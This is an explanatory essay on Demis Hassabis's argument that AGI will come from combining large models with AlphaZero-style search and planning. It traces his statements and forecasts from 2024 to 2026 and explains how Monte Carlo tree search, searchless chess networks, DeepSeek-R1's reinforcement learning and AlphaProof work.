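# Demis Hassabis's thesis that search and planning on top of large models lead to AGI

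## What Hassabis claimed, and how he has restated it

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, in 2010. Its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Since at least 2023 he has argued that the large models behind today's chatbots will be part of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) but probably not all of it. By AGI he means a machine with all the cognitive abilities of human beings. He thinks developers will also have to add search and planning of the kind that AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero used to choose their moves. He made this case most fully in *Demis Hassabis*, an hour-long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2024.

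A large model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next by training on very large amounts of text, and often on images, audio and video. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score, and adjusts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A world model is a learned predictor of what happens next, including the effects of an action.

Search means generating many possible continuations and comparing them before choosing one. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions towards a goal by predicting their consequences. Search is one way to plan. A chess program, for example, can compare thousands of lines of play and then make the first move of the best one. But a program can also search without planning, as when it tries thousands of formulas until one fits some data. Planning can also involve hardly any search, as when a traveller works out one sensible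 route to the airport. Hassabis often doesn't distinguish between the two, as in the phrase "planning search", but a success for one is not necessarily a success for the other.

### What he means by AGI

The argument depends on how much a system must do before it counts as AGI, and Hassabis requires a lot. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, a January 2026 interview at Davos with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026), he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, and stressed that he meant all of them. The system would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture or a new theory of physics on the scale of general relativity, not just solve an equation or settle an existing conjecture. In art, it would have to found a new genre, as Picasso did, rather than produce a pastiche of known styles. He also included physical intelligence,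 the control over a body that athletes have. When Kantrowitz objected that this sounded like superintelligence, Hassabis answered that individual humans have done these things. He reserves the word superintelligence for what no human brain could do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, sets a lower bar for AGI. In the October 2023 interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he told Patel that AGI is a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. Most people never produce a theory of physics, so a large model that handled ordinary work and study as well as most people do might pass Legg's test with no search added and still fail Hassabis's. Some of the disagreement over whether large models are enough comes from these different definitions of AGI.

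### The argument of February 2024

What Hassabis told Patel comes apart into four premises:

1. Large models will be part of AGI.
2. They are probably not enough alone.
3. Planning like AlphaZero's, on top of the model, supplies what is missing.
4. Outside games, people can usually specify goals well enough for this to work.

He did not number them, and he held them with quite different degrees of confidence.

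Hassabis first said that making large models more accurate predictors of the world is "clearly a necessary, but probably insufficient component of an AGI system". Later in the interview, Patel asked whether AGI could come from reinforcement learning alone, with no human data to start from. Hassabis saw no theoretical reason why not, and said that some people at Google DeepMind work on that. Taken strictly, his answer means that large models are not necessary after all. But he still made the practical claim that starting from existing human knowledge is "by far the quickest way to get to AGI", because people have already collected a great deal of it on the Web and existing algorithms can absorb it. That claim is enough to support his prediction about which kind of system will arrive first.

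He was much less sure that large models will fall short. Patel asked him about the scaling hypothesis, the view that applying more compute and data to simple, general learning methods is enough to produce general intelligence. Hassabis called it an empirical question and said no one knows the answer. He also admitted that five or more years earlier, he would have guessed that forming concepts and abstractions might take a further algorithmic breakthrough, perhaps something closer to the brain. Large models then turned out to pick up concepts implicitly. This weakens his case a little, because his earlier guess about the limits of scale was at least partly wrong, and his claim that large models will not be enough alone is a similar guess.

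He had some grounds for doubting that progress would follow automatically from size. Developers can often predict a model's training loss, the measure of its prediction error, before they build it, but they cannot always predict its ability at mathematics or other tasks from the loss. This makes the results of scaling hard to forecast, but it is not evidence that scaling will stop working. He concluded that AGI needs both scale and new inventions, which he called "a loose betting". He described DeepMind's effort as split roughly evenly between the two, which lets it proceed without knowing whether scaling alone would be enough.

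The third premise is the distinctive one. In Hassabis's sketch, the large model predicts what would follow from a step. A planning mechanism uses those predictions to make a concrete plan to reach a goal, perhaps by chaining lines of reasoning, and search explores the very large number of possibilities. Patel objected that this takes a lot of computation, since AlphaGo had to run a network at every node of its tree of moves. Hassabis replied that hardware keeps improving and that a better model needs less search. At the start of the exchange he called the combination "a super promising direction", and about ten minutes later he said "you'll need" it. He gave no new evidence between the two statements, and the evidence he gave came from board games.

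Human thought is an awkward case for this premise. Hassabis treats the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, yet he told Patel that brains are not built for Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero uses this method to grow a tree of possible moves, spending most effort on the branches that look best so far. Hassabis says Einstein compensated with an extremely accurate mental model of physics. With such a model, a thinker can reach an unusual point in the tree of ideas, where a little searching is enough to find something original. If that is right, general intelligence takes a very good model and some search, but not necessarily a lot of search or AlphaZero's kind.

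Hassabis also wanted to use AlphaZero's approach to generate training data. AlphaGo and AlphaZero improved by playing against themselves, and he was "very optimistic" that large models could get past a shortage of human data in similar ways, by conversing with one another or by learning in realistic simulations. He granted that general data about the world is harder to make than games of Go. This claim about training is independent of the claim that a finished system must search before it acts.

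A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, and a program can learn from that result. Patel asked what would replace it when a language model produces a line of thought. Hassabis agreed that a clear score was one reason DeepMind had worked on games, and that defining the right objective for real-world problems "can be a lot harder". But he said there are usually ways to specify the goal, even in science. AlphaFold is a fair example. At Stanford in May 2026, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published, he explained that a protein presumably folds to minimise its free energy, which gives a clear objective. He added that biologists had already worked out about 150,000 structures from which a program could learn.

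A new genre of painting has no such measure, and a new theory of physics also has none until someone tests it. Hassabis's definition of AGI requires both, so this premise has the least support for the most demanding parts of that definition.

### Where the idea came from

Hassabis described combining the two kinds of system as a product plan before he made the argument about AGI. In June 2023, he told Wired about Gemini, which Google DeepMind was building to compete with OpenAI's GPT-4. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4* quotes him as saying that Gemini would combine "some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the language abilities of large models. VentureBeat, reporting on the same interview, said the purpose was to add new planning and problem-solving capabilities. Eight months later, after the first Gemini models had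 come out, he told Patel that this sort of planning was still "kind of missing from our current large models".

The design is older still. At Stanford, Hassabis described DeepMind's first big success, a program that learned Atari games from pixels, as deep learning to interpret the input, with reinforcement learning on top to make decisions and plan. McDowell records him explaining that in AlphaGo a learned model narrowed down more possibilities than any program could check one by one, and that he thought a similar approach would work for proteins. The 2024 thesis keeps this design but uses a far larger and more general model as the base. Hassabis has seen the design succeed several times, which is a reason to take his judgment seriously. But those successes all came in domains with a clear objective, and he is not a neutral judge of his own laboratory's method.

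Legg gave a more theoretical version in October 2023. He started from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI is built around Solomonoff induction, a method of predicting sequences that uses data extremely efficiently but that no real computer can carry out. Adding search and a reward signal to this predictor produces a general agent. Legg told Patel that if large models are very good sequence predictors, a lot of the problem is already solved, and a powerful general system is "just sort of another step". The analogy supports building the predictor first and adding search on top. It is a weaker guide to how hard the second step is, because AIXI has no limits on computation, and most of the practical difficulty is in searching with limited computation.

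Legg was also firmer than Hassabis about why search is needed, saying "requires" where Hassabis said "probably". He pointed to Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee, which professional commentators at first took for a mistake. According to Legg, the move did not come from the human games in AlphaGo's training data. The program had rated it unlikely but plausible, and found by searching that it was very good. He said the language models of 2023 could blend what they had seen but were essentially mimicking human ingenuity, and he did not expect systems to step truly beyond their training data "until we have powerful search in the process". Legg wanted to use the same methods for safety. He thought a system should use its world model to work out what each option would lead to, judge the options ethically, and only then act, instead of giving the first answer it produces.

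### The restatements of 2026

In January 2026 Hassabis told Kantrowitz he was sure that large models would be the key component of the final AGI systems, and he rejected the researcher Yann LeCun's view that they are a dead end. The only debate left for him was whether they are "a key component or the only component". If pushed, he still leaned towards needing one or two more big innovations, so he still doubted, after two years of rapid progress, that large models would be enough on their own.

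But his list of what was missing had grown. It now included continual learning (the ability to go on learning after training ends), better memory, more efficient use of the context window (the material a model can take into account at once), and better long-term reasoning and planning. He had already told Patel in 2024 that assistants lacked episodic memory, among other things. Continual learning had become a central problem, which he said "has not been cracked yet". He hoped AlphaZero's methods might help with this too, because AlphaGo Zero, an intermediate version, had kept learning on top of what it already knew. But he said it remained to be seen whether techniques from games would carry over to the messy real world.

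This widening changes what would count as success for the thesis. If a laboratory reached AGI by solving continual learning, without any AlphaZero-like search, Hassabis would have been right that large models alone were not enough but wrong about what had to be added to them.

He also put more emphasis on world models and described them in more physical terms. In 2024 he had spoken of turning large models in general into reliable world models. In the Davos interview his example was Veo, Google's video generator, which has to capture roughly how liquids and objects behave to produce a realistic scene. He told Kantrowitz that such a model would be essential for AGI because it would let a system plan over long periods in the real world. People routinely plan this way, as when a student spends four years on a degree to get a better job in ten. A robot would need such a model to imagine many possible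 movements and pick one. Google intended to eventually merge these abilities into a single model.

Hassabis gave the shortest version on 10 March 2026 in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), an essay for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match. The three ingredients he expected to be critical for AGI were Gemini's world models, AlphaGo's search and planning techniques, and the use of specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which a general model could call whenever it needed a protein's structure. Tool use was not among the four premises of 2024. The essay omits continual learning and memory, which were prominent in January, perhaps because it was an anniversary piece about AlphaGo's legacy. According to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), he again named both as obstacles, along with uneven reasoning, at an event with the start-up investor Y Combinator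 that April.

In 2024 Hassabis said that current models lacked search, but in his 2026 essay he wrote that the latest Gemini models already used some of the techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He credited an AlphaGo-inspired approach with the gold-medal performance of Gemini's Deep Think mode at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. He also set a higher standard for creativity than Legg had, writing that Move 37 was only a glimpse of it and that true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go. By that standard, Move 37, the best-known achievement of search in Go, falls short of what AGI requires.

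### The forecasts

As Hassabis added to his argument, he also moved his expected date for AGI closer. He gave two of the forecasts in May 2026, one in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) and the other in the Stanford conversation, whose transcript Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June. Others are known secondhand. The April 2026 figure comes from a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The latest, which he gave in an interview with The Wall Street Journal, comes from Tasneem Kanchwala's summary in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

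| Date of statement | Forecast for AGI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | would not be surprised by AGI-like systems within a decade | Patel |
| December 2025 | five to ten years | 24matins |
| January 2026 | five to ten years | Kantrowitz |
| April 2026 | very likely within five years | 澎湃新闻 |
| May 2026 | about 2030, with 2029 possible | Axios, Stanford Graduate School of Business |
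| October 2026 | two to three years | Kanchwala |

In nine months, the latest date in Hassabis's forecast range for AGI moved from about 2036 to about 2029. DeepMind's founders thought of AGI as a 20-year project in 2010, so his May 2026 forecast matched their original schedule and his October forecast is slightly ahead of it.

The reasons he gave in May had little to do with search. He told Axios that he was increasingly confident the industry had found the right technical path, and pointed to agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. He also described "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive but the systems do not yet improve on their own. In April, according to 澎湃新闻, he had named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, which an advocate of pure scaling could also have said.

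On 5 August 2026, between the May and October forecasts, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. Hassabis moved towards AGI strategy and scientific applications, so he no longer directly runs the program in which Google would put his thesis into practice.

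Hassabis shortened his forecast without making his definition of AGI easier to meet. Kanchwala reported that in October he still defined AGI as the full range of human cognitive abilities, and that he had proposed a test for it that involves rediscovering general relativity. In January he had said that the systems of the day were "nowhere near" that kind of invention.

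## How AlphaZero combines a learned model with search

The planning that Hassabis wants to put on top of large models comes from four programs that DeepMind built over about five years: AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. In all four, a neural network takes a board position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search then uses those estimates to look ahead.

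### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Each program did without something its predecessor needed. In the 2016 AlphaGo, one network learned from human games to predict experts' moves, then improved by reinforcement learning. Another network used games the program had played against itself to learn to predict the winner from a given position. AlphaGo judged a position by combining this prediction with rollouts, in which a fast, crude player finishes the game from that position.

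In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started from a network with random weights and gave it only the stones on the board and the rules. They also merged the two networks into one and dropped the rollouts. After three days of training, the program won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. It ran on 4 of Google's specialised TPU chips, compared with 48 for the older program.

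AlphaZero removed the parts of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change what the position means, so AlphaGo Zero had turned every position into eight training examples. Chess and shogi (Japanese chess) lack that symmetry. AlphaZero, introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), dropped this step and used one algorithm for all three games with almost identical settings. Each game still needed its own trained network, so only the method is general. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, credits AlphaZero with showing for the first time that a game program could be both general and strong. In a longer test a year later, summarised in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), it played 1,000 games against the chess engine Stockfish, winning 155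 and losing six.

AlphaZero still needs the rules, because it uses them to work out which position follows a move. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and others at DeepMind described in Nature in 2020, plans with a model it has learned itself, and plays both board games and Atari games. Learning the model matters most for Hassabis's thesis, because nobody can give a program the complete rules of the real world.

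### How AlphaZero chooses a move

The method is Monte Carlo tree search. The current position is the root of a tree, and each legal move is a branch leading to another position. The program grows the tree through repeated simulations, and each simulation has four steps:

1. **Select.** Starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest score under the rule below. It does the same in the next position, and so on, until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.
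2. **Expand.** It adds that position's legal moves to the tree.
3. **Evaluate.** The network gives each of those moves a probability (the policy) and estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win (the value).
4. **Back up.** The program carries the value back along the path to the root. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its average value changes accordingly.

When the simulations are finished, the program plays the move with the most visits at the root. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older programs that judged positions by playing games out partly at random, which AlphaZero does not do.

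The selection rule gives each move the score

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

- Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through this move.
- P is the probability that the network gave the move before any search.
- N is the number of simulations that have taken the move.
- The total visits are the sum of N over all the moves available in the position.
- c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

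Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula, which shrinks as N grows, favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has hardly tried.

Suppose c is 1 and the program has run ten simulations from a position with three legal moves. The square root of 10 is about 3.16, so move A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 3.16 / 8, or about 0.34.

| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration term | Score |
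|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.16 | −0.04 |

The next simulation goes to move B, although the network had given A twice the probability. If the search stopped here, the program would still play A, which has seven visits. But if B keeps averaging 0.4, it gets the next 16 simulations and leads by 18 visits to 7 before the program tries A again. Because the final choice depends on visits, a single lucky evaluation is unlikely to decide the move.

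Traditional chess engines use alpha-beta search, which assumes the best reply at every turn, so one badly wrong evaluation can travel up to the root. Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaZero's averaging over many positions lets the network's errors cancel out, and that this may be why it succeeded when earlier engines that paired neural networks with alpha-beta search had fallen behind. Stockfish has since added a fast neural network to its alpha-beta search, so the difficulty was not permanent.

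### How the network learns from the search

AlphaZero generates its own training data by playing both sides of a game and running a search before every move. During training it picks moves in proportion to their visits, with some added noise, so that the games vary. For each position it stores the share of visits that each move received, written π, and the final result of the game, z. The developers then adjust the network to reduce

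(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where v is the network's value estimate, p is its probability for each move, and the sum runs over the moves. They also add a small penalty on large weights. The squared term pulls the value towards the actual result. The other term pulls the network's probabilities towards the search's visit shares.

In the worked example, a search that ended with 7, 18 and 1 visits would give targets of about 0.27, 0.69 and 0.04. The network had given B a probability of 0.3 and learns to move it closer to 0.69. When a similar position comes up, the search favours B from the start and can spend its simulations further down the tree. It then finds better moves, which become the next targets. The game results keep this loop from reinforcing its own errors, since a search that consistently misjudged positions would lose games.

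To compare this with learning from people, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human Go games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did and played better at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. They also matched AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and kept some handcrafted features. AlphaGo Zero won by 89 games to 11.

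Hassabis's proposal resembles Master more than AlphaGo Zero, because it starts from human knowledge and adds search afterwards. He argues that this is the quickest route to AGI, and the network trained on human games did lead early on, which fits his view. The Go results give no reason to think that this route also produces the strongest final system, although Master's handcrafted features make it an imperfect comparison with AlphaGo Zero.

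### How much search adds

The contribution of search is clearest when it is switched off. Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's network in a tournament without search, so that it played whichever move it gave the highest probability. The network alone reached an Elo rating of 3,055, while the same program with five seconds of search per move reached 5,185. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about three games in four, so at a gap of 2,130 points the network alone would almost never win a game against the full program.

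Still, 3,055 is a high rating for a program that does not look ahead. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 used search on 176 graphics processors and was rated 3,144. After two years of improvements to the networks, a network alone nearly matched that rating.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in chess. It tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, a newer open-source program built on the same ideas, with and without search.

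| Program | Policy only | Value only | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Leela's value network without tree search comes within about 50 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations. This is good evidence for Hassabis's claim that a better model needs less search to reach a given standard. But search added 440 points to Leela's value network and 478 to AlphaZero's, so the better model gained almost as much from it. A laboratory that wants the strongest player has reason to improve the model and keep the search.

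In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training compute can substitute for search compute. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board, and varied how much the models searched during play. On a 9×9 board, ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times more search compute at the same playing strength, until the search was down to a single position, which is equivalent to no search.

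The result surprised Jones, who had expected search during play to need much less compute than training. He reasoned that search has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise. By the same reasoning, training should be the better use of compute for a system that answers many similar questions, and search for a rare, hard problem. Hex on a 9×9 board is small enough for a program to play perfectly, so the rate at which training can replace search may not hold for harder tasks. Training also included a 64-position search at every move, so the best-trained models could do without search during play because they had already learned from a great deal of it.

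### Grandmaster chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues took this idea furthest. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to play chess without looking ahead. It had 270 million parameters, far fewer than a typical chatbot. The network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search.

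So a large network can do in one step what once took a lot of search, which counts against any claim that strong play requires search during the game. But the network learned from move values that Stockfish had computed by searching, so the search was done beforehand, to make the training data. The researchers took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the value of every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates and took about 8,864 days of engine time.

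The network also played worse than Stockfish, which produced its training data. Against other programs on Lichess, the network was rated 2299, while Stockfish was rated 2713 at the speed used to produce that data. The researchers thought programs might punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, but noted that ratings earned against people and against programs may not be comparable. The network had trouble finishing won games too. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch between plans and risk a draw. The researchers let Stockfish choose the move in those positions, so the "searchless" player still used a little search.

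The paper also notes that a network trained this way is unlikely to become much better than the engine that labelled its data. AlphaZero instead learns from its own search, which gets stronger as the network improves. For Hassabis, who wants AGI to produce ideas that no human has had, this is probably the best argument for keeping search in training, even if the finished system hardly uses it.

The strongest chess programs still search while they play. Better models reduce the amount of search a program needs, but Stockfish, the best chess program of 2026, relies more than Leela on fast evaluation and a very large search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on the same computer-chess list in April 2026.

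### Counting positions

To answer Patel's objection about how much compute search requires, Hassabis compared how many possibilities different chess players consider before making a move. Brute-force engines such as Stockfish and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, might look at millions of possible moves. AlphaZero looks at tens of thousands of positions, and a top human player looks at a few hundred. He concluded that people have the best models and brute-force engines have hardly any model.

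His order is right, but his figures for the machines are much too low for match play. The AlphaZero paper reports that AlphaZero searched 80 thousand positions per second and Stockfish 70 million. With a minute for each move, AlphaZero could examine about 4.8 million positions per decision and Stockfish about 4.2 billion. "Tens of thousands" does fit games at one second per move, which Silver and colleagues used to track AlphaZero's progress during training.

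DeepMind's publicity may have caused the confusion. In the 2018 article by Silver and colleagues, the text gives 60 thousand positions per second, but a graphic next to it gives "tens of thousands" per decision. That same year, VentureBeat reported that Hassabis used per-second rates for the machines but about 100 positions per decision for a grandmaster. The confusion doesn't affect the ratio between the two programs, which is nearly 900 to 1.

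The human figure is about right, though it varies a lot with the position. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, asked 48 Swiss players to think aloud about one position. The masters mentioned 58 positions on average, and no one mentioned more than 177. Weaker players searched about as much or somewhat less, so the masters' better understanding improved their moves without reducing their search. *Adaptive expert decision making* (2004) reports that stronger players searched more and deeper in more complex positions, with some figures ten times higher than in earlier studies. Skilled people seem to use their better models partly to search further when a position requires it.

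The numbers also don't show that people have better models than AlphaZero. People search less because they can't search more, and they lose to the program. A fair test would limit the program to searching about as many positions as a person does. The grandmaster-level results of Ruoss and colleagues suggest that a network would do well under that limit, at least in fast chess.

They also don't fully answer Patel, who asked about computation. AlphaZero searched far fewer positions than Stockfish but used the same minute per move, because its large network takes much longer to evaluate each one. Its training also took 5,000 TPUs to generate games and another 64 to train the networks. Running a language model at every node would require even more computation per evaluation, so the search would have to visit far fewer nodes to compensate.

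Hassabis's example of Einstein is an extreme case of the same trade-off. In AlphaZero's terms, Einstein had such accurate P and value estimates that he needed to consider few ideas. This is plausible, but no one can count the ideas he considered. It is also in some tension with Move 37, which AlphaGo's network alone had underrated. A model trained on what people already think may be least reliable at judging original ideas, so a system would need more search to find them.

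### What games provide

Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge that developers would have to replace before AlphaGo Zero could learn a different game. The most important item is the rules, which the program uses to find the legal moves, work out the exact position that follows each one, and recognise when a game is over and who has won. The search can therefore look 20 moves ahead without any error in the board positions. MuZero showed that a program can learn a good enough substitute for the rules in games, but small errors in a learned model can build up over a long plan.

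A program can also list every possible move. AlphaZero's network chooses among 362 possible moves in Go and 4,672 in chess, though a typical chess position allows only about 30. The selection rule requires this list because it gives each move its own P, Q and N. A scientist deciding what to try next has no complete list of options, and neither does a language model choosing its next line of argument, unless someone first defines what counts as a single step.

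Finally, games quickly produce the clear results that Hassabis valued. AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million finished games in nine hours. Mathematics comes close to offering such quick, clear results when a computer can check the proofs, which helps explain why DeepMind applied the method to it with AlphaProof. By contrast, a research programme or a business plan may take years to produce a single result.

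## Search and planning with language models

To use AlphaZero's method on a language model, developers must first decide what counts as a move. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token is a move, the model has around 100,000 options at every step, while a chess player has 30 or so. Ten tokens therefore allow about 10⁵⁰ sequences, compared with about 6 × 10¹⁴ for ten chess moves. The model's probabilities rule out most of these as nonsense, but a choice between two sensible words seldom decides whether an argument works. If a move is a whole answer, the search can compare only finished answers and can't abandon a bad argument halfway. A reasoning step seems a better unit, but ordinary text has no clear boundaries between steps.

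The search also has to judge unfinished lines of reasoning. AlphaZero's value network learned to judge positions from the results of millions of games. Most questions people ask a language model have no such result, and no verifier, which is anything that can check a proposed answer, such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests. Attempts to solve these problems test two of Hassabis's premises: that planning like AlphaZero's supplies what large models lack, and that people can usually specify goals well enough outside games.

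### Tree search around a model, and inside it

Researchers can use board games to test the first of these premises without having to address the second. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters only on games written as text. Given a position and a move, the model writes the next position, lists the legal moves and estimates the chance of winning after each one. It can therefore stand in for both the rules of chess and AlphaZero's network.

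The researchers added search in two ways. In external search, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model at every node. If the model's output doesn't fit the required format, the program avoids that branch. For internal search, they trained the model further on search trees written as text. The model then writes its own tree and picks a move in a single response.

| External search, simulations per move | Estimated chess rating |
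|---|---|
| None | 2,923 |
| 100 | 2,988 |
| 500 | 3,131 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 |

Each doubling of the search between 100 and 2,000 simulations added about 50 rating points. The absolute ratings are less reliable than these gains because the team calibrated them against Stockfish ratings set at fast time limits, and the program is too slow to play at those limits. With internal search, the model also played better the more tokens it spent on its tree. In one position it first preferred a losing move, then found the only winning move by looking one step further along its three best lines.

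Explicit tree search can make a language model much stronger, and a model can also learn to do some of the search itself. But the chess model learned its values from Stockfish, and the trees it imitated also relied on Stockfish's evaluations. No such engine exists for general conversation, and Schultz and colleagues call designing a good value function for it an open question.

### What failed at DeepSeek, and what worked

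The Chinese company DeepSeek tried tree search on general reasoning problems and gave it up. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers prompted a model to divide its answers into tagged steps, then used Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a value model, to answer a set of questions. They trained both models on the results, hoping that each round would improve the next, as in AlphaZero. To keep the tree manageable, they limited how far each node could expand, which could leave the search stuck on mediocre answers. Training a value model to judge individual steps also proved very difficult, which made it hard for the models to keep improving.

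The method that worked for them was simpler. For each question the model writes 16 complete answers. A program gives each answer a reward, r, mainly for reaching the correct result, and the training algorithm computes

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

The method then makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. The method doesn't need a search tree, a value network, or judgments of individual steps.

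This training raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work, go back and try other approaches, although the researchers had given it no worked examples to imitate. The same training did not meaningfully improve the AIME results of smaller early models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which fits Hassabis's view that a good model has to come first.

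DeepSeek's negative result is only moderately strong evidence against tree search. It comes from one team's early attempts, and DeepSeek warns against concluding that the approach can't work. Tree search could still improve answers when the team had a ready-made value model. The team struggled to get the system to improve itself through search, as AlphaZero had done to become so strong. Others have kept working on this, and *DeepSearch* (2025) brings Monte Carlo tree search back into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

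Trying several answers still helped DeepSeek-R1 after training. It solved 79.8% of the AIME problems in a single attempt and 86.7% when the researchers took its most common answer over many attempts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, rose only from 9.3% to 13.4% with 64 attempts, since extra attempts do little for a model that keeps making the same mistakes.

### AlphaProof

In the programming language Lean, a mathematician builds a proof from short commands called tactics, and the software checks each step. Like the rules of a game, Lean thus determines which moves are allowed and whether the player has won. Hassabis calls AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built on Lean, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture.

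Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain how they adapted the search in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. A tactic can be almost any string of text, so the program can't list every option as it does in chess. Instead, a language model with 3 billion parameters generates a limited number of tactics, and the search samples more along the most important paths. The program loses one point for each tactic, so a position's value estimates how many steps remain. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the program has to prove every part, and it values the position according to the hardest one.

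The model first learned from code, mathematical text and human proofs. The team then used a version of Gemini to turn about a million problems written in ordinary language into 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. A wrong translation could still be useful for training, since it gave AlphaProof another statement to work on.

With two minutes of search on one chip, AlphaProof solved 33.2% of a set of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. Twelve hours of search raised this to 43.7%. For harder problems, AlphaProof generated variants of the problem and trained on them before trying again, which brought the total to 58.3% at 500 chip-days per problem. Much of the gain at the highest levels of computation therefore came from extra training rather than more search.

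At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who helped grade the solutions, as being very impressed that the program had found "a non-obvious construction". The result is the best direct evidence for the combination Hassabis proposed, although it comes from a field where a computer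 can check every step.

### Learned reasoning and parallel reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use this chain productively, and that results improved with both more training and more time to think. OpenAI didn't publish the method in detail. *o1 a technical primer* argues that o1 uses no explicit search algorithm and has instead learned to search implicitly as it writes. DeepSeek later trained a model with an openly described method that uses no tree search, and it scored about the same as o1 on AIME (79.8% against 79.2%). This result makes the primer's account plausible but doesn't prove that OpenAI used the same method.

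At the 2025 Olympiad, Gemini's Deep Think mode reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems, for 35 points. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering. The team also used new reinforcement learning techniques and gave the model a collection of good solutions and some general hints.

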